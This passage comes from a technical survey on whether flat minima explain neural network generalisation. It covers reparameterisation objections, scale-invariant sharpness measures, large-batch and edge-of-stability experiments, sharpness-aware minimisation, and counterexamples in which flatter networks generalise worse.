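Dinh and colleagues' more general argument applies to any network. Suppose a researcher replaces the weights $w$ with new parameters $\eta$, where $w = g(\eta)$. The network can still compute the same functions, and they generalise as before, but at a minimum the Hessian $H$ becomes $J^{\top} H J$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. With a single weight, this multiplies the curvature by the squared slope of $g$. If $g$ has slope 10 near one minimum and slope 1 near another, the first minimum becomes 100 times sharper relative to the second. Dinh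 and colleagues concluded that a correlation between flatness and generalisation means nothing until researchers specify the parameterisation.

Some changes of this kind are common in practice. Weight normalisation, for example, writes a weight vector as $w = s\,v/\lVert v \rVert$ and trains the scale $s$ and the vector $v$. The length of $v$ has no effect on the function, so every minimum has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp or arbitrarily flat in $v$. Measures of how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs have a similar problem, because they depend on how the researcher preprocesses the inputs.

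Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, replied that the inconsistency comes from leaving out a metric, the matrix $G$ that defines distances between weights. Researchers usually take $G$ to be the identity and drop it from their formulas. If they keep $G$, transform it along with everything else, and compute the trace, determinant or eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$, they get the same results in all coordinates. Substituting $w = 10\eta$ multiplies both $H$ and $G$ by 100, so $G^{-1}H$ doesn't change.

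This formally answers the coordinate argument, but it doesn't determine which metric is relevant to generalisation. It also doesn't answer the rescaling argument, as Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge. The weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) are two points in the same coordinate system, and with $G$ equal to the identity their traces are still 4 and 200. A natural alternative is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predictions change when its weights change. In networks with more weights than they need, however, moving the weights in some directions doesn't change the predictions at all, so this matrix has no inverse.

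### Whether training reaches the distorted minima

If two networks compute the same function but differ in sharpness, sharpness cannot be what makes a function generalise, however the networks are trained. Sharpness could still predict generalisation, because the theorems prove only that there are minima it ranks wrongly, not that training finds them. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima standard training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

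*Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) defends Hessian measures against this objection, though not against others. It argues that rescaling distorts gradients as well as curvature, yet gradient descent still finds good solutions because nobody changes the parameterisation during training. In the two-weight example, the gradient is (0.2, 0.22) at the point (1.1, 1) and (2, 0.022) at the equivalent point (0.11, 10). The analogy is only partial, because gradient descent uses the gradient to take the next step from one point, while a generalisation measure has to compare networks whose layers may have different scales.

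Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, tested what happens when training continues from a rescaled point. They trained a small fully connected network on 500 MNIST images to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. It reached zero training error after 140 passes through the data, and after 639 passes they rescaled its layers with $\alpha = 5.9$. Sharpness jumped, and the steep slopes at the new point briefly caused training errors. Further training quickly reduced the sharpness and returned the network to almost the same function as before. The result comes from one small network, but it supports the view that ordinary training doesn't stay at extremely unbalanced points.

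Smaller differences in scale can still matter. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, compared networks that differed only in weight decay, which directly affects the size of the weights. Ordinary worst-case sharpness had a Kendall's tau of −0.30 with the generalisation gap, so it tended to order the networks wrongly, while a version that allows for weight size reached 0.53. Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that flatness correlated with test accuracy when they trained a small network with plain stochastic gradient descent, but the correlation broke down under two other optimisers, even though accuracy hardly changed. The breakdown was milder on a larger convolutional network. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) examines whether Muon, a newer optimiser, might favour solutions that look flat or sharp for reasons other than simple rescaling.

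### Combining curvature with the size of the weights

In the two-weight example, multiplying each curvature by the squared weight cancels the effect of rescaling. Several measures achieve this cancellation in larger networks.

The Fisher–Rao norm, which Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, combines the weights with the Fisher information matrix $I(w)$. For the loss $\ell$ on a single example,

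$$\lVert w \rVert_{\mathrm{fr}}^2 = w^{\top} I(w)\, w = \mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot \nabla_w \ell)^2\big]$$

It measures how strongly the loss on individual examples responds when all the weights grow by the same percentage. In a ReLU network with $d$ layers and no additive constants, increasing every weight by 1% increases the outputs by about $d$%. Liang and colleagues used this property to prove that

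$$\lVert w \rVert_{\mathrm{fr}}^2 = d^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left\langle \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}, f \right\rangle^2\right]$$

The right-hand side contains only the depth, the outputs $f$ and the loss, so any two weight settings of one architecture that compute the same function have the same norm. This is the most complete invariance among the measures discussed here, but the norm keeps little of the original idea of flatness. With the absolute error as the loss, it is $d$ times the root-mean-square output. If the labels follow the network's own predicted probabilities, the squared norm equals $w^{\top} H w$, but even then it reflects the curvature only in the direction of the weights.

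Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, went back to the PAC-Bayes bound and traced the problem to the use of one noise level for all the weights. They gave each layer $l$ its own noise level $\sigma_l$, to be chosen after training at a small fixed cost. The part of the bound that depends on this choice is approximately

$$H_l\,\sigma_l^2 + \frac{\lVert W_l \rVert_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_l^2}$$

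where $H_l$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for the layer and $\lambda$ is a constant. The first term is the sharpness and the second comes from the divergence. The best compromise between them is $\sigma_l^2 = \lVert W_l \rVert_F / \sqrt{2\lambda H_l}$. Substituting it gives, up to a constant factor, the matrix-normalised sharpness:

$$\sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_F \sqrt{H_l}$$

Multiplying a layer by $\alpha$ multiplies its norm by $\alpha$ and divides $\sqrt{H_l}$ by $\alpha$, so their product stays the same. For the two-weight network, this product is about 2.8 at both points. The derivation also gives a principled way to combine sharpness and norm in a single number, a problem Neyshabur and colleagues had left open.

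A finer rescaling still changes this measure. Dividing the weights that enter one hidden unit by $\alpha$ and multiplying the weights that leave it by $\alpha$ also preserves the function. Tsuzuku and colleagues give an example with $\alpha = 10$, applied to the first hidden unit:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 50 & 6 \\ 70 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

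The product of the spectral norms rises from about 72 to about 433, so the norm-based bounds that contain this product have the same defect as raw sharpness. The path norm doesn't change, because every route through the unit uses one incoming and one outgoing weight. To handle the rescaling of single units, Tsuzuku and colleagues gave the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ the noise level $\sigma_i\sigma'_j$ and minimised the bound numerically. They call the result normalised sharpness. A separate noise level for every weight would also work, but a fixed term in the bound would then grow with the number of weights, making the bound no better than one based on counting parameters.

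Tsuzuku and colleagues tested normalised sharpness on Wide ResNets, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Its correlation with the gap in accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the Hessian trace. The comparison relied on random labels and used a different loss for each measure. The trace was computed with ordinary cross-entropy and normalised sharpness with a loss that standardises the network's outputs, so the improvement may not come from the weight scaling alone.

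Relative flatness starts from a different question: why should stability under changes to the weights have anything to do with new data? Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, consider one layer with weight matrix $W$ and treat its inputs $\phi(x)$ as features of the example $x$. For any matrix $A$,

$$W\big(\phi(x) + A\phi(x)\big) = (W + WA)\,\phi(x)$$

Changing the weights in proportion to their size thus has the same effect as moving the features of every training example. If new examples have features close to those of training examples, and the same labels, a network that tolerates such changes to its weights will also do well on the new examples. The measure that follows from this argument is

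$$\kappa(W) = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'} \rangle \, \operatorname{tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

where $w_s$ is row $s$ of $W$ and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives for rows $s$ and $s'$. Rescaling whole layers leaves it unchanged, and so does rescaling single units, except those that feed the chosen layer. Petzka and colleagues remove that exception by first dividing each feature by its spread over the training set.

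Unlike the other derivations, this one states a condition on the data: labels must stay constant around each training example's features. Petzka and colleagues controlled this condition in synthetic data and found that the correlation between relative flatness and the gap in loss weakened, and eventually disappeared, as the classes moved closer together.

Adaptive sharpness changes the region in which the search for the highest loss takes place. Kwon and colleagues limit each perturbation relative to the size of the weight it affects:

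$$\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon \rVert_p \le \rho} \hat{L}(w + \epsilon) - \hat{L}(w), \qquad T_w = \operatorname{diag}(|w_1|, \dots, |w_N|)$$

Their proof of invariance takes only a few steps. Let $A$ be a diagonal matrix of positive factors that leaves the loss unchanged for all weights, so that $\hat{L}(Aw) = \hat{L}(w)$. At the rescaled weights $Aw$, write each perturbation as $\epsilon = A\epsilon'$. Then

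$$\hat{L}(Aw + A\epsilon') = \hat{L}(w + \epsilon') \quad\text{and}\quad T_{Aw}^{-1}A\epsilon' = T_w^{-1}\epsilon'$$

The perturbations allowed at $Aw$ therefore correspond one to one with those allowed at $w$ and give the same losses, so the maximum is the same. This holds for rescalings of whole layers and of single units. Scaling the perturbations by the norm of a whole layer would not give invariance to single-unit rescaling, which changes the weights within a layer by different factors.

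Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that, for a small radius $\rho$, the average-case version is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \sum_i w_i^2 H_{ii}$, which is the scaled trace from the two-weight example. They also checked that the invariance covers the main rescalings in residual networks and transformers.

Keskar and colleagues' original measure comes close to this, but the 1 in its limit on each weight's movement, $\epsilon(|w_i| + 1)$, breaks the invariance. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the measure is about nine times as large at (0.1, 10) as at (1, 1), a smaller distortion than the factor of 50 in the trace.

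### The scale of the outputs

All of these measures still depend on how large the network's outputs are. Multiplying the last layer by 2 leaves every predicted label unchanged but makes the network more confident, which changes the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a two-class model has a single weight $w$ and scores the right label $w$ higher than the wrong one on every training example. Its loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-w})$, and its curvature $H$ is roughly $e^{-w}$ when $w$ is large. Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 changes no predictions but reduces the scaled curvature $w^2 H$ from 0.166 to 0.0045, which makes the model look 37 times flatter.

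Ordinary training produces this effect, because it keeps increasing the outputs after the network has fitted every label. In Zhang, Reid and colleagues' experiment, worst-case sharpness went on falling after the training error reached zero, while the network's labels on the training and test images stayed the same. Weight decay works in the other direction by keeping the outputs small. Granziol therefore predicted that it would make solutions sharper even when it improved generalisation, and tested this on MNIST with logistic regression, which has a single layer:

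| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 |

With only one layer, rescaling between layers can't be the cause. In a network with 100 hidden units, weight decay raised accuracy on new images from 94.4% to 96.7%, while training accuracy stayed close to 97%. The gap between the two fell from about 2.5 percentage points to zero, yet the Frobenius norm of the Hessian rose from 0.12 to 0.16. This objection is more practical than Dinh and colleagues' because it concerns networks that training produces.

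Tsuzuku and colleagues' remedy is to divide the class scores for each example by their standard deviation before computing the loss:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(f(x)_i - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average score. Doubling the last layer no longer has any effect, but the measure now describes the sharpness of a loss that training did not minimise.

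Scaling a network's outputs changes the gap in loss but not the gap in error. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) illustrates this with two-layer networks on MNIST. Scaling up the trained weights increased the gap in cross-entropy, because the loss on misclassified test images can grow without limit while the loss on correctly classified ones can only fall to zero. A measure should therefore stay constant under this scaling if it is meant to predict the gap in error, but not if it is meant to predict the gap in loss.

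### Symmetries that remain

Changes other than rescaling can also preserve a network's function. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines one in the last layer of a classifier, where softmax turns class scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper proves that a flatness-based quantity can still grow without limit as this vector gets longer, and proposes using the smallest value that any such shift can produce.

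The formula for adaptive sharpness has the same weakness, because the shift leaves the Hessian unchanged but can make the factors $w_i^2$ arbitrarily large. The shift doesn't change the ordinary trace, so here the correction introduces a dependence that the raw measure didn't have. Kwon and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. That problem disappears if perturbations to the biases have a fixed size. Plain gradient descent can't produce the shift in the last layer, because the cross-entropy gradients for the different classes sum to zero, though optimisers that adjust each weight's step separately could.

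| Measure | Rescaling layers | Rescaling one unit | Common shift in the last layer | Output scale under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Fisher–Rao norm | same | same | same | changes |
| Matrix-normalised sharpness | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Normalised sharpness | same | same | changes | changes |
| Relative flatness | same | same, if features are standardised | same | changes |
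| Adaptive sharpness | same | same | changes | changes |

Standardising the class scores removes the dependence in the last column for normalised and adaptive sharpness. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) takes a more general approach to the other columns. It treats all weight settings that a known symmetry connects as one point and defines flatness on the resulting space. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) instead accepts measures that depend on scale, arguing that rescaling is only one of many ways to write the same function with different weights.

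Invariance removes one reason for a measure to fail, but it doesn't ensure that the measure predicts generalisation. A constant, for example, is invariant but predicts nothing. *Rényi Sharpness* calls invariance necessary but not sufficient for studying correlations with generalisation. Petzka and colleagues compared several measures on 110 versions of a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Relative flatness correlated most strongly with the gap between training and test loss. The Fisher–Rao norm, the only other invariant measure, had the weakest correlation, behind the ordinary Hessian trace and the plain norm of the weights.

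## Experiments that change sharpness through training

Rescaling a finished network changes its sharpness but not its predictions, so it cannot show whether the flatter solutions that training finds generalise better. To test that, researchers have changed how networks are trained and compared their sharpness and test error. Nearly all the studies discussed here report errors or accuracies rather than losses. Where the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, a difference in test error is also a difference in the generalisation gap.

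### Large batches and sharp minima

Most training methods estimate the gradient of the loss from a batch of examples and use it to update the weights. Larger batches make it easier to divide the work among processors, but practitioners had noticed that they often gave worse results on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing 10% of the training set. They used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and trained until the loss stopped improving. The table gives averages over five runs. TIMIT is a collection of speech recordings, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Sharpness is the largest rise in loss within their box for $\epsilon = 0.001$, as a percentage of one plus the training loss.

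| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
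| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six cases, the large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate on new data. Average training accuracy was above 98%, so poor fitting explains little of the difference, except perhaps on TIMIT, where large batches reached 98.4% and small ones almost 100%. But the size of the increase in sharpness was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and by a factor of 9 for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

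Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp regions, while large-batch training stays in the first one it enters. To test this, they trained networks with small batches for 100 passes through the data, saved the weights after each pass, and continued from each saved point with large batches. Large-batch training reached sharp solutions that generalised poorly when it started from the earliest points, and flatter solutions with better test accuracy when it started from later ones.

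When they tried to improve large-batch training by randomly rotating, shifting and reflecting the training images, however, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% test accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% and 63.1%. The large-batch solutions still had sharpness values of 469 and 271 respectively, while the small-batch values were similar to those in the table. These large-batch networks were therefore tens of times sharper than their small-batch counterparts but generalised at least as well. The two shallow networks still scored between one and two percentage points lower with large batches than with small ones.

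### Longer training and retuned learning rates

For a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger batch means fewer weight updates. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) argued that having fewer updates, rather than the batch size itself, causes the loss of accuracy in large-batch training. They found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates.

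They made three changes to training with batches of 4,096. First, they raised the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient to set the size of each step. The variance of a step is proportional to $\eta^2/M$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $M$ is the batch size, so a batch 32 times larger needs a learning rate $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times higher to keep the same variance. Second, they applied batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values by their mean and spread, over groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch. Third, they trained for more passes until the number of updates matched small-batch training. The columns below add these changes one at a time, and the figures are accuracies on held-out images.

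| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Smaller normalisation groups | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 63.2% |
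| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.6% |

The higher learning rate alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy in four of these five networks, and all three changes together recovered essentially all of it.

Extra updates are not always necessary. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a warm-up period at lower rates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), this avoided any loss of accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images. Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, used batches of about 32,000 images and reached a comparable accuracy of 74.9% in 90 passes, with several other adjustments. Hoffer and colleagues found that proportional scaling worked less well on CIFAR-10.

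These results show that networks trained with large batches don't have to generalise badly, but they don't refute the case for flatness. Hoffer and colleagues informally argue that the weights must travel further to reach a flat minimum, which assumes that flat minima matter. The results do change how to read the original experiment, because Keskar and colleagues compared networks that differed in batch size, gradient noise and number of updates, and any of these could have affected sharpness and test accuracy separately.

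### The edge of stability

The learning rate also limits sharpness directly. Suppose a loss has a single weight $x$ and constant curvature $a$, so that it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$. Its gradient is $ax$, and one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1 - \eta a)\,x_t$$

With $a = 20$ and $\eta = 0.09$, each step multiplies the weight by −0.8, so it jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer to it. With $\eta = 0.11$, each step multiplies it by −1.2, so it moves further away. The boundary between these two cases is $a = 2/\eta$. With many weights, the same limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

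Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained neural networks with gradient descent on the whole training set at once. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose to about $2/\eta$, the stability limit for learning rate $\eta$, and then hovered at or just above it while the loss kept falling unevenly. In one run, they lowered the learning rate from $2/200$ to $2/300$ partway through training. The eigenvalue, which had levelled off near 200, immediately started to rise and stopped near 300. When they approximated infinitely small steps on a VGG network, which removes the limit, the eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

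Two runs with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 will therefore tend to reach eigenvalues near 200 and 100, whether or not they generalise differently. Changing the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can also alter sharpness, because standard (Polyak) momentum raises the limit and Nesterov momentum lowers it. If a higher learning rate improves generalisation for some reason other than flatness, flatness will still correlate with good generalisation. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that this eigenvalue is connected to generalisation, and they don't know why it keeps rising.

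The rule holds less exactly in ordinary practice. Under cross-entropy loss, the eigenvalue usually drops at the end of training because the network becomes more confident. Under stochastic gradient descent, the eigenvalue doesn't settle at a fixed value, although large learning rates and small batches keep it lower.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Learning rates and batch sizes change sharpness only as a side effect. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, targets it directly. They started from a PAC-Bayes bound that limits the loss on new data by the worst training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights, plus a term that grows with $\lVert w \rVert^2/\rho^2$. They replaced that second term with ordinary weight decay, so that training minimises

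$$\max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_2 \le \rho} \hat{L}(w + \epsilon) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one step uphill:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch at the current weights $w$.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ in the direction of steepest increase, to $w + \rho\, g/\lVert g \rVert$.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
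4. Go back to $w$ and take an ordinary training step using the second gradient.

For small $\rho$, a first-order expansion shows how the second gradient differs from the first:

$$\nabla \hat{L}\!\left(w + \rho \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right) \approx g + \rho\,\frac{Hg}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

The extra term is the gradient of $\rho\lVert g \rVert$, so SAM behaves approximately like training with a penalty on the steepness of the loss. Its effect is strongest along directions of high curvature.

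Each SAM update needs two gradient computations, so on the CIFAR datasets Foret and colleagues let the runs without SAM train for up to twice as many passes and reported the better result. The ImageNet rows below give the best result from 100, 200 and 400 passes. AutoAugment is a stronger set of image alterations, and PyramidNet with ShakeDrop is a large network that was already heavily regularised.

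| Network | Data and training | Test error without SAM | Test error with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, basic augmentation | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, AutoAugment, long training | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, basic augmentation | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | CIFAR-100, AutoAugment | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22.3% | 20.9% |
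| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |

SAM had a much larger effect when many of the training labels were wrong. After Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, ordinary training reached 26.2% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set and SAM reached 77.9%. SAM also lowered sharpness. In a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after training with SAM.

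This is strong evidence that SAM is a useful training method, but weaker evidence that it works by finding flat minima. The bound concerns a single perturbation for the entire training set, whereas in practice SAM computes a separate perturbation for each small group of $m$ examples. Test error tended to be lower with smaller groups, which the bound gives no reason to expect. Including the second-order terms that SAM's approximation omits follows the gradient of the intended objective more closely, but it made the results worse in Foret and colleagues' initial experiment. Sharpness computed over small groups predicted the generalisation gap better than sharpness over the full training set, so that kind of flatness might still explain the improvement.

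### Lower sharpness without better generalisation

When a training method lowers both sharpness and test error, the lower sharpness may be only a by-product of the method and not the reason test error fell. Cases where sharpness falls but test error doesn't are more informative, because they show that lowering that measure of sharpness is not enough to reduce test error.

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton trained a VGG-11 network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy, starting from the same initial weights each time. With batches of 100, higher learning rates lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and raised test accuracy, as the flatness account predicts. With batches of 5,000, higher learning rates still lowered the eigenvalue, which stayed close to $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate,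 but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving.

They found the same split with SAM. Increasing $\rho$ from 0 to 0.1 lowered the eigenvalue at both batch sizes, but test accuracy rose only with small batches. With large batches and a learning rate of 0.005, it fell slightly. This fits Foret and colleagues' finding that SAM works better when it computes perturbations over fewer examples.

Changes in the eigenvalue did not match changes in generalisation in other settings either. When Kaur and colleagues raised the learning rate and batch size in proportion, the eigenvalue fell but generalisation stayed the same. Very high rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered the eigenvalue but made generalisation worse. Batch normalisation improved generalisation without consistently lowering the eigenvalue.

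These experiments reached the flat solutions through ordinary training, so the objection that Dinh and colleagues' rescaled networks are artificial does not apply to them. They concern only the largest eigenvalue, though, and Kaur and colleagues say that other measures, such as the trace, might behave differently.

### Equally flat solutions that generalise differently

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied the trace in a problem simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The rest are irrelevant. For squared loss and a network $f$ that fits all $n$ training examples exactly, the trace reduces to

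$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_w f(x_i) \rVert^2$$

The flattest solution is therefore the one whose outputs on the training inputs respond least to small changes in the weights.

Wen and colleagues proved that, in a two-layer ReLU network without biases, every flattest solution generalises once the number of training examples is somewhat larger than $d$. Their guarantee holds because minimising the trace also limits a norm of the weights. Flatness therefore helps in combination with a norm, as it does in the PAC-Bayes bounds.

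Adding biases to the first layer removes the guarantee. A hidden unit without a bias responds to about half of all possible inputs, but a bias can keep it at zero for every input except one training example. A network can therefore memorise the training set by using one unit per example and outputting zero everywhere else. Another network uses only four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is always right. Wen and colleagues proved that both networks have the smallest possible trace, which is $4\sqrt{31} \approx 22.3$ for $d = 30$. Although their traces are equal, the memorising network fails on nearly all new inputs when the training set contains 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

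They then trained four kinds of network on 100 examples with $d = 30$, using SAM with a batch size of one. Earlier theory suggests that this version of SAM favours solutions with a small trace. The normalised networks used simplified versions of batch normalisation and layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units' values separately for each example.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
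|---|---|---|
| Without biases | yes | yes |
| With biases | no | no |
| With simplified batch normalisation | yes, for certain training sets | yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

In the network with biases, minimising sharpness was harmful: SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse, and its test performance started to decline after 4,000 passes. With layer normalisation, some solutions of minimal sharpness also memorise the training data, yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than the trace must have determined which of the equally flat solutions SAM reached, but Wen and colleagues did not identify it. A penalty that lowers sharpness can thus improve generalisation for other reasons.

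The networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so the results don't show how often this happens in image recognition. But they rule out a general theorem that the flattest solutions generalise, and they show that a change as small as adding biases can change whether they do.

### Sharper networks that generalise better

Some experiments on image networks found the opposite. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained networks with and without common regularisation methods. They used the same ten sets of initial weights and the same data order for every method. The table shows averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The gap is a difference in accuracy, and higher values of the last two measures mean sharper solutions.

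| Training | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 0.07 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

SAM made the networks sharper by both measures. The baseline was the flattest network and had the largest gap. The sharpest network had the smallest gap, and its value on each measure was more than 100 times the baseline's. Both measures stay the same when layers are rescaled, so Dinh and colleagues' objection can't explain the result.

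Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network learns. They tested this by training a small network to separate points from two concentric circles. Moving the circles closer together required a tighter boundary between the classes. The network still classified every training and test point correctly, but both sharpness measures rose. Randomising labels also increased sharpness, and the relative flatness measure reached values orders of magnitude higher. Sharpness can therefore accompany either memorisation or a correct but tight boundary.

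Differences in confidence may explain part of the ResNet result. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained all the networks for the same number of passes but did not match their training losses. The baseline reached about 100% training accuracy, compared with about 98% for augmentation with SAM. The baseline's confidence also differed from its test accuracy by 18.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for augmentation with SAM. Greater confidence shrinks the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, so the baseline may look flat because it is overconfident, and neither measure corrects for this. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that good generalisation requires sharp solutions, but both measures still failed in practice, because ordinary regularisation reversed their ranking.

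The pattern had exceptions. On CIFAR-100, weight decay made networks sharper and slightly lowered test accuracy, from 53.0% to 52.1%. On TinyImageNet, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43, which agrees with the original account of how SAM works.

### Preventing flatness during grokking

Wen and colleagues' memorising networks show that flatness is not sufficient for good generalisation. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) argues that flatness is still necessary, when measured by an invariant measure called relative flatness. The paper uses grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but starts to generalise only much later. This delay lets researchers see which other changes coincide with the improvement. One candidate was neural collapse, in which a network's internal features for each class cluster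 around a single point.

Timing alone gives only a correlation, so the study also added a term to the training loss that kept the network from becoming flatter. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues' summary, this made it harder for the network to move beyond memorisation. Their own results with sharper, regularised networks don't directly contradict this, because those results come from comparing different training methods, whereas the grokking experiment concerns how flatness develops during training.

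*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* questions whether the intervention acted on relative flatness at all. The training term used an upper bound that is easier to compute. For last-layer weights $W$, features $h$ and predicted class probabilities $p$, the bound for one example is

$$\lVert W \rVert_F^2\,\lVert h \rVert_2^2\,\big(1 - \lVert p \rVert_2^2\big)$$

Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes this bound but not exact relative flatness. Training that raises the bound can therefore increase the part of the weights that all classes share, which has no effect on predictions. Each step multiplies that part by a factor greater than one, so it grows exponentially. All five CIFAR-10 runs designed to test for this growth crossed the paper's threshold by the fourth epoch.

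The paper also compared 45 pairs of networks that made the same predictions but had bounds differing by a factor of 100. After one training step with the extra term, the networks in every pair made different predictions. In small networks trained on modular subtraction, the paired networks disagreed on 15–21% of examples. When the paper removed the shared part of the weights from the bound, the networks in each pair stayed almost identical. The factor of 100 was deliberately extreme. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the shared part initially increased the bound by only 10–12%, and weight decay reduced this further.

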